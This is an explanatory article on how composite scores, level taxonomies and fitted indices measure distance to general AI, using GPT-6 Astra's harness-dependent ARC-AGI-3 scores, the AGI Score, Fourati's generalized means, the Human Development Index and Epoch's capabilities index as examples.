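# Composite scores and capability levels as measures of progress toward general AI

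## What it takes to measure the distance to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. In recent years, several groups have built scales meant to track progress towards it. Some combine a system's results on many tests into a single number. Others sort systems into named levels or rate each ability separately. The scales differ in which abilities they cover, how well a system must perform and which people they compare it with, so the same model can look close to AGI on one scale and far from it on another.

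A disagreement of this kind became public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he ended by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

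A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that Brockman had not named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and neither had Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who also declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI was more careful than Brockman, its president. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

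One widely reported test result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare systems. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. In April 2026, Semafor reported that even the top models scored below 1%, and that François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, thought any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. Five months later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for the new model, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

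ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, responded the same day with *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which confirms the 99.9% score and reports a second score of 62.7% from a run with different software around the model. ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in capability but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

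### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,100, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of about $18,800.

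OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% therefore mixed two conditions, since Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed its own harness in a footnote, where it said the altered settings better match real-world use and do not specifically target this test. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, as TNW notes after admitting to the same mistake in its own coverage. That is still a very large jump.

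There is a decent case that the higher of the two results is the one that bears on AGI. Business Standard likens the retained reasoning to a person's memory of what they have just tried, and ARC Prize's human players could use their memories. If the aim is to measure what a system can do in use, removing a feature it has in use seems arbitrary. ARC Prize replies that systems from different companies can be compared only through a shared interface, and that a future AGI should manage the test under the Standard conditions anyway. The case for the higher result is also harder to defend when applied to other models. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. A harness tuned to one test may contain part of the solution, but anyone who treats 99.9% as a sign of AGI has to explain why Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness should not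 also qualify.

ARC Prize's statement that Astra surpassed people rests on a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The foundation tested about 500 members of the general public without selecting for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Astra, in the adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Leaving out people who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder for Astra to beat. The comparison covers only actions, and one based on money or hours could give a different result.

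Human baselines for the earlier ARC tests were less thorough. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition, two people tried the private tasks of the first test. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For the second test, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. In both cases, "Humans solve 100%" described the participants' combined results, so it does not show that any one person would have solved every task.

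The adapter runs also show saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter harness, which left almost no room to measure any benefit from extra reasoning. The top score came at the "high" setting, and Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturation would not prove AGI, because the games have closed, deterministic rules and the world does not. It does count failure as evidence against a claim to AGI, since it expects an AGI to be able to pass the test.

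### The same model on a moving index

A single test covers a narrow range of tasks, so several organisations combine many. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis merges its results into an Intelligence Index. In the table OpenAI published at launch, Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of this index, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9) and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7). A few days later the firm was using version 4.3, for which it says it upgraded a test of work in a computer terminal and added one of business workflows. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra a score of 53, tied with Fable 5.1 for first place and six points ahead of Sol. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page listed a score of 57.

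The drop from 61 to 53 and the rise to 57 reflect changes in the basket of tests. Such shifts are harmless as long as readers know which version they are looking at, but the changes in the gaps between models are more awkward. Astra led its predecessor by 0.3 points on the older version and by 6 on the newer, where it also no longer trailed Fable 5.1. Within a week, the same firm gave two quite different measures of how much progress Astra represented.

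Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, publishes its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. After Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham described the moment in OpenAI's announcement as "end of one era, start of another". Neither index has a score designated as AGI.

The individual results behind such an index can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis found Astra about 90 points above Sol on a test of multi-week office projects, measured in Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On GDPval-AA, which draws on paid tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 points below Sol. AI researchers use the word jaggedness for large differences in one system's performance between tasks or abilities, compared with a typical human. Identifying jaggedness requires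 a human baseline on each test, because if a system scores 98% on one and 41% on another, the second test may simply be harder.

Individual scores quickly go out of date. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65. The argument had hardly changed, though. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes how Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still could not drive fully autonomously,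 though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, but again nobody had said what the threshold was.

### Threshold, position and unit

Measuring how far a system is from AGI requires a stated threshold, a scale that includes both the threshold and the system's position, and a unit for the gap between them. Brockman placed Astra at or beyond a threshold that he did not state. ARC Prize gave a position and a human reference point, but it considers the threshold to be somewhere beyond the highest possible score on its test. Artificial Analysis gave a position in points, but the value of a point changed with each version of its index, and it set no threshold.

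There are several thresholds for general AI. The AGI Score, a composite that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, defines 100% by the abilities of a well-educated adult. Levels of AGI, a taxonomy by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the median skilled adult, meaning the median among adults who have the skill in question. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. The median translator and the median programmer are seldom the same person, so a system that matches both already exceeds nearly every individual. OpenAI's Charter, which Business Standard quotes, sets the threshold at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do better than people without someone directing each step, and only abilities that people are paid for count. Driving, LeCun's example, is paid work and so is relevant to this definition, but it might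 not appear on a scale of purely mental abilities.

ARC Prize instead sets its threshold at a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this standard, what a system already knows matters less than how efficiently it learns something new. A model that learned the work of every profession from its training data but could learn nothing further might meet the Charter's threshold but not ARC Prize's.

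Measuring the distance to general AI also requires units of equal size. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, so the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a tenth of a second or by ten minutes. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. The claim that a system has closed more of the gap this year than last makes sense only on an interval scale. The claim that it has come 60% of the way also requires a starting point, which is set by convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

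Test percentages often do not form an interval scale, so equal differences in score can reflect unequal differences in ability. The 37 points between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results and the 55 points between Sol and Astra on the Standard harness are differences in score. How much ability each point represents depends on how hard the games are, and the narrow range of the adapter results suggests that a point near the top does not represent as much ability as one near the bottom.

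### Three ways to describe a system

A composite score is one number computed from results on several tests or ability domains. A level taxonomy is an ordered set of named categories with a rule for placing a system in one of them. An ability profile is a set of ratings, one for each ability, with no overall score.

An invented example with two abilities shows the difference. System A solves written problems at 90% of the level of a reference adult, but retains what it learned last week at only 10% of that level. System B scores 50% on both. The composite is the simple average of the two scores, with AGI at 100. The taxonomy has three levels. Level 2 requires at least 40% on both abilities, and level 3, which counts as AGI, requires at least 80% on both.

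| System | Profile (problems / retention) | Composite | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 50 / 50 | 50 | 2 |
| A with better problem-solving | 100 / 10 | 55 | 1 |
| A with better retention | 90 / 40 | 65 | 2 |

The composite puts both A and B 50 points short because A's strength at problem-solving makes up for its poor retention, an effect called compensatory aggregation. This does little harm if a user needs the two abilities on separate occasions. But some jobs, such as running a project over several weeks, need both at once. A's retention is then a bottleneck, a weak ability that limits what the system can do however strong its other abilities are, and B may well be more useful. The average also reflects somebody's decision to count a point of retention as worth exactly a point of problem-solving.

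The levels separate A from B only because of the rule for assigning them. If the taxonomy used the average with the same cut-offs, both would be at level 2. A's improvement from 90 to 100 on written problems also doesn't change its level. And because the levels are ordinal, a system two levels short of AGI is not necessarily twice as far from it as a system one level short.

The profile keeps both ratings, so it shows that A is 10 points short on one ability and 90 points short on the other. But it does not settle whether A or B is closer to AGI. Getting a single distance requires choosing weights or a rule for combining the two ratings, which produces a composite or a level again.

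## Averaging ability domains into one percentage

Unlike the indices of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, the AGI Score has a stated threshold. It comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published in October 2025. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the score is based. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of ability. The definition leaves out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

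### From ten abilities to one number

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory sorts human mental abilities into three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists derived it by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It is an open question whether a theory of differences between people applies to machines, but the theory did provide a checklist that was not designed around the strengths of current AI.

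*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains of the AGI Score to McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities and form ten domains from the rest, each counting for 10% of the total. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well, but this may not hold for AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reflect their uncertainty about which abilities matter most in a machine.

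The table shows how they graded two OpenAI models in 2025, with each domain marked out of 10.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Anything from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
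| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from one session to another | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
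| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory retrieval, for example, is worth ten points. Six are for fluency, one for each of six tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in 60 seconds. A system earns the point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. To earn the other four, which are for avoiding hallucinations, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual questions, without searching the internet. Both models earned four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

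To test long-term memory storage, the examiner presents something new, such as a short story, a face or a phone number, then asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero because neither had any appreciable memory of this kind.

Much of the grading is manual. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks with examples. They name existing benchmarks for many tasks, but a good benchmark result is usually not enough to show that a model can do the task. For many of the points, a grader must also check that the model has not memorised the answers, for example by rephrasing the questions. Graders can always use the best tests available at the time, so the definition should outlast any particular dataset, but the score depends on their judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different estimates, and leave readers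 to decide whether a grader has been reasonable. They do not report how closely independent graders agree, so it is hard to know whether a difference of two or three points between models is meaningful.

Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a later model. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 results for its frontier model. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has said that newer models made him more confident in his forecast of when a system will reach 95%, but he did not give a new score. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

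### The distance from 57% to 100%

The paper defines a system with an AGI Score of 100% as an AGI, but it did not find that anything special happens at that score. It notes that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree guarantees. The standard varies between tasks. The fluency tasks require the performance of a typical well-educated adult. The science points require the top mark on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. That mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Full marks on a pattern-finding test require the 90th percentile of a human population. The paper reports no results from people who took the whole battery, so it is unclear how many adults would reach 100% or what a typical adult would score.

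Points on this scale represent unequal amounts of ability, so a score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the work is done. Many points depend on passing a cut-off. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. A successor that reduced this to 6% would have removed most of the problem without earning a point, while a further reduction to 4% would earn all four available points. Something similar has already happened in visual reasoning, where the two available points require more than 80% on each of five tests. On part of one of these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, but GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning.

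Points in different domains are even harder to compare. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a legal score and a quantitative score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where an increase of 0.05 in each need not represent the same amount of improvement. In the AGI Score, GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten of them came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound, and seven came from better reasoning. The difference in points does not establish that the gain in reasoning was the smaller achievement.

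The 43 missing points vary just as much. Khoja and Hiscott, who describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, take the optimistic view that ordinary research and engineering can supply 33 of them. They expect the other ten, which are for memory storage, to require a breakthrough that nobody had yet made, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

The weights can also make a famous result look minor. Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3, the test behind the claims about Astra, to a card-sorting task worth one point out of a hundred.

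### Strengths that conceal a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading. In their example, a system with full marks in nine domains but zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile along with its score.

The AGI Score lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another, which fits badly with its authors' comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Khoja and Hiscott also write that the whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If so, GPT-5 was nowhere near halfway to general AI.

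The argument for allowing compensation is that one ability can sometimes substitute for another. Long context windows let models take in whole codebases, which partly replaces memory, and search tools partly replace reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a simple average gives too much credit to a system without memory. But if developers can make the workarounds good enough, a zero for memory storage exaggerates the handicap. How far one ability can replace another is an empirical question, so anyone choosing a formula has to guess.

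The guess does not affect the threshold. No domain can earn more than ten points, so a system reaches 100% only by earning all ten in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly describes the definition as parity with a well-educated adult across the full ten-domain profile. Strengths can offset weaknesses in a score of 57% or 90%, but not in a score of 100%. The formula does affect how far below the threshold a system appears to be.

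### A mean that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, and he proposes a family of formulas that penalise imbalance. They are all versions of the generalized mean. For ten domain scores, s1 to s10, and an exponent p, it is

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The generalized mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When p is -1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more influence. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

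Systems A (90 and 10) and B (50 and 50), the invented examples from the previous section, both have an arithmetic mean of 50. But A's geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18, while B's power mean is 50 for any exponent.

Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too generous, and the harmonic mean so strict that an uneven system can score almost zero. He therefore averages M(p) over all values of p from -1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the total in the table, but this makes little difference.

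GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes more of a difference, because the geometric mean depends on the product of the ten scores. If one score is zero, the mean is zero, however high the other nine are. The harmonic mean would involve dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of 0.000001, which he says can be regarded as a minimal detectable competence.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's other nine scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their product is about 0.00726. Multiplying this by a floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives a geometric mean of about 15%. With the same nine scores, a floor of 0.0001 gives about 24% and a floor of 0.01 gives about 39%. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula takes scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give about 10%. He reports 16%, which fits a scale from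 0 to 1.

A floor of 0.000001 is hard to justify if the floor is supposed to be the smallest competence that a grader can detect, because the smallest step in a domain is one point out of ten, or 0.1. With a floor of 0.1, GPT-5's geometric mean is 49%. Fourati's average over p is only somewhat less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean is. On the published domain scores, it rises from about 23% with his floor to 36% with a floor of 0.01 and 48% with a floor of 0.1. Most of the difference between his result and the AGI Score therefore comes from a constant that he introduced to prevent a numerical problem.

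The geometric mean also weights improvements strangely. With the smallest floor, raising GPT-5's visual processing from 40% to 100% would increase its geometric mean from 15% to 17%, while raising its memory storage from zero to 1% would increase it to 39%. Fourati simulates a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, but the geometric mean rises from 15% to 54%. He interprets such jumps as showing that modest progress in the weakest ability greatly improves overall coherence. He may be right, but the formula would produce the same jump even if memory turned out to be unimportant.

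The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list by McGrew in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If they were combined into one domain with a weight of 20%, GPT-5 would score 20% in that domain and would no longer have a zero in any domain. The arithmetic mean would still be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 49%.

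In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain. GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to nearly zero because the model fails on rhythm and music, and its reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But almost any broad ability includes some narrow skill that a given system lacks, and most people have a few such gaps too. Anyone applying a strict formula must first decide which gaps are serious enough to count.

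### Agreement with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results from other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort about 10%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's 24% on his measure than to 58%. For GPT-4, he uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model scored roughly 6%, compared with 7% on his measure.

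But these percentages have no common unit. A score on ARC-AGI-2 is the share of puzzles that a model solves, so it depends on how hard ARC Prize made the puzzles. If ARC Prize had included easier ones, GPT-5 would have scored higher without being any more capable. A share of puzzles and an average of generalized means can't confirm each other the way two measurements in the same unit can, because they could be close by coincidence. Two pairs of numbers, each from a different test, are also very little evidence.

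Later results make coincidence the more likely explanation. In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 with 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best scores passed 90% that year. A model would need about 90% on Fourati's measure to match those scores, but with his floor, a system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in memory storage reaches only about 38%. So unless developers also gave these models long-term memory, the two numbers now differ widely. The domain scores needed to check this are missing.

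In his second example, Fourati applied his formula to 17 benchmarks and calculated 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. The arithmetic mean of the 17 scores is 72%. The two results are close because none of the scores is near zero. However, none of the benchmarks tests memory between sessions, and Fourati acknowledges that any such percentage reflects only the abilities the tests cover.

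Even lasting agreement between the measures would not show that both had detected the same weakness. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) points out that systems can reach the same ARC score in qualitatively different ways. They can also fail for different reasons. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. They suspect that poor perception limited the models more than poor reasoning did. GPT-5 scores low on Fourati's measure mainly because it lacks long-term memory, which ARC-AGI-2 does not require.

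### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and national income per head. For two decades, the index was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1. A country could fully offset a drop in its life expectancy score with an equal rise in its income score, however unbalanced the two scores had become. In 2010 the programme switched to the geometric mean, so that a poor result in one dimension would pull down the whole index.

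The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised the new formula in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He calculated how much extra income per head a country would need to keep its HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The figure was almost $9,000 in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore still improve its HDI with a little economic growth. Jeni Klugman, who had led the 2010 report, and her co-authors replied that the index measured people's capabilities and was never meant to put a price on life.

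The 50 cents follow from the use of a geometric mean. The programme had set the bottom of the income scale at $163 a year, and Zimbabwe's income per head was $176, so its income score was barely above zero. The geometric mean is meant to stop strengths from hiding a weakness, but when one score is that low, a tiny improvement in it outweighs a large loss elsewhere. GPT-5's memory storage score is also near zero, so a small gain there would have the same effect.

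The HDI had two advantages over Fourati's measure. Its lower limits came from published conventions about income and life expectancy, which critics could examine and dispute. And because the index had only three components, Ravallion could translate the trade-offs into dollars and years of life, which made their implications obvious. It is much harder to say how many points of auditory processing an extra point of memory storage should be worth.

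### Weights and sensitivity tests

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to such choices. It warns that the weights in an arithmetic mean are rates of exchange between indicators, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it counts the same thing more than once when several indicators partly measure it.

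In the AGI Score, perception affects the points in several domains. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points together, and a system also needs to handle images or sound to earn eight of the ten points in working memory and two of the points in reasoning. A text-only system would therefore lose at least 30 points, which is part of the reason GPT-4 scored so low.

Someone who regards memory storage as essential might give it 30% of the weight and divide the other 70% equally among the nine remaining domains. GPT-5's arithmetic mean would then fall from 57% to about 44%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 21%. One point in memory storage would count as much as nearly four points in mathematics. But because this is still an arithmetic mean, strengths in other domains would still offset the missing memory, though less than under equal weights. Leaving memory storage out, perhaps because workarounds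 seem good enough, would raise GPT-5's result to 63%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that their results depend on such choices, but they give a total for only one set of weights. The handbook recommends a sensitivity test, in which the makers of an index vary their assumptions and show how much the result changes. For GPT-5, with the published 2025 domain scores, such a test looks like this:

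| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights (the AGI Score) | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean, memory storage weighted at 30% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean, memory storage left out | 63% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.000001 | 15% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.01 | 39% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.1 | 49% |
| Geometric mean, memory storage and retrieval merged | 49% |
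| Fourati's average over p, floor of 0.000001 | 23% |
| Fourati's average over p, floor of 0.1 | 48% |

GPT-5 appears to be between 37 and 85 points away from AGI, depending on the formula used to combine its domain scores. But it scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in seven, so no formula that rewards higher domain scores could put GPT-4 ahead. Rankings can depend on the formula when each system is better at something. If a new model remembered more than GPT-5 but was worse at mathematics, which of them looked closer to AGI could depend on the choice of weights or exponent.

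## Fitting one capability score to many benchmarks

The weights in the AGI Score and Fourati's penalty for imbalance are judgements. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses a statistical fit to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how much a result on it reveals about a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which researchers at Epoch AI developed with two colleagues from Google DeepMind, with funding from DeepMind. The method is meant to address the problem that no single test can show progress over a long period, because Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, and many models have no test in common.

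The dataset in the paper contains 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it is empty. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and collected the other results from outside sources, including leaderboards and AI companies' reports. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer results.

### A curve for each benchmark

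The method borrows from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items together from the results. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. An item is normally a single question, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item, because for many benchmarks only the overall score is available. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

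score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and as C falls below D it drops towards zero.

The slope determines how fast the score changes around the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the first of the ARC puzzle tests, has a slope of 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but only over a short stretch of the scale. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about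 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Fitting a capability score doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that one benchmark should count more than another, as a weighted average does. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and the choice affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that if they arbitrarily split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count roughly twice as much, even though the questions were the same.

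### Comparing models that took different tests

An invented example shows how the fit works. Models X, Y and Z have each taken an easy test, a hard test or both. To keep the arithmetic short, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 100. The scores in brackets are predictions for tests the model did not take.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
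| X | 50% | (3%) | 100 |
| Y | 90% | 20% | 122 |
| Z | (97%) | 50% | 136 |

X scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 100. Y scored 90% on the easy test, and rearranging the formula gives C - D = ln(0.9/0.1)/0.1, or about 22, so Y's capability is 122. Y scored 20% on the hard test, which puts it about 14 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 136. Z scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 136.

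X and Z each took a different test, and both scored 50%. Z's capability score is still 36 points higher, because Y's results on both tests show how much harder Z's test is. Real data contain many results like Y's that link tests, and they rarely agree exactly. Ho and colleagues therefore look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

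If Z also took the easy test, the result would add very little. A score of 96% would imply a capability of 132 and a score of 98% a capability of 139, so a few badly worded questions could move the estimate by 7 points. On the hard test, the difference between 49% and 51% corresponds to less than one point. A model with any capability above 130 is expected to score at least 95% on the easy test, so Z's estimate would depend mainly on the hard test.

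The same thing happens at the other end of the curve, where almost every model scores near zero on a very hard new benchmark, so the results barely distinguish a hard test from an impossible one. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

The easy test's difficulty of 100 and the slope of 0.1 were arbitrary. Predicted scores depend only on the slope times the difference between capability C and difficulty D. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both.

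Ho and colleagues set their scale by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. In a reply to readers of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's makers specified GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the current documentation doesn't specify a reasoning effort.

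Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index's absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that the index has no maximum. GPT-5 scoring 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more capable, since different anchors would have given a different percentage.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. With the slopes quoted above, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Each multiplier is the same wherever on the scale the rise starts, which is an improvement on raw percentages.

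But the linearity comes from how the formula is written. Take c = e^C and d = e^D as the measures of capability and difficulty instead. The formula becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

and gives exactly the same predictions, because it depends on the ratio of c to d in the same way that the original depends on the difference between C and D. Steady progress on the first scale is exponential growth on the second. No benchmark result could show which of them has the true units of ability.

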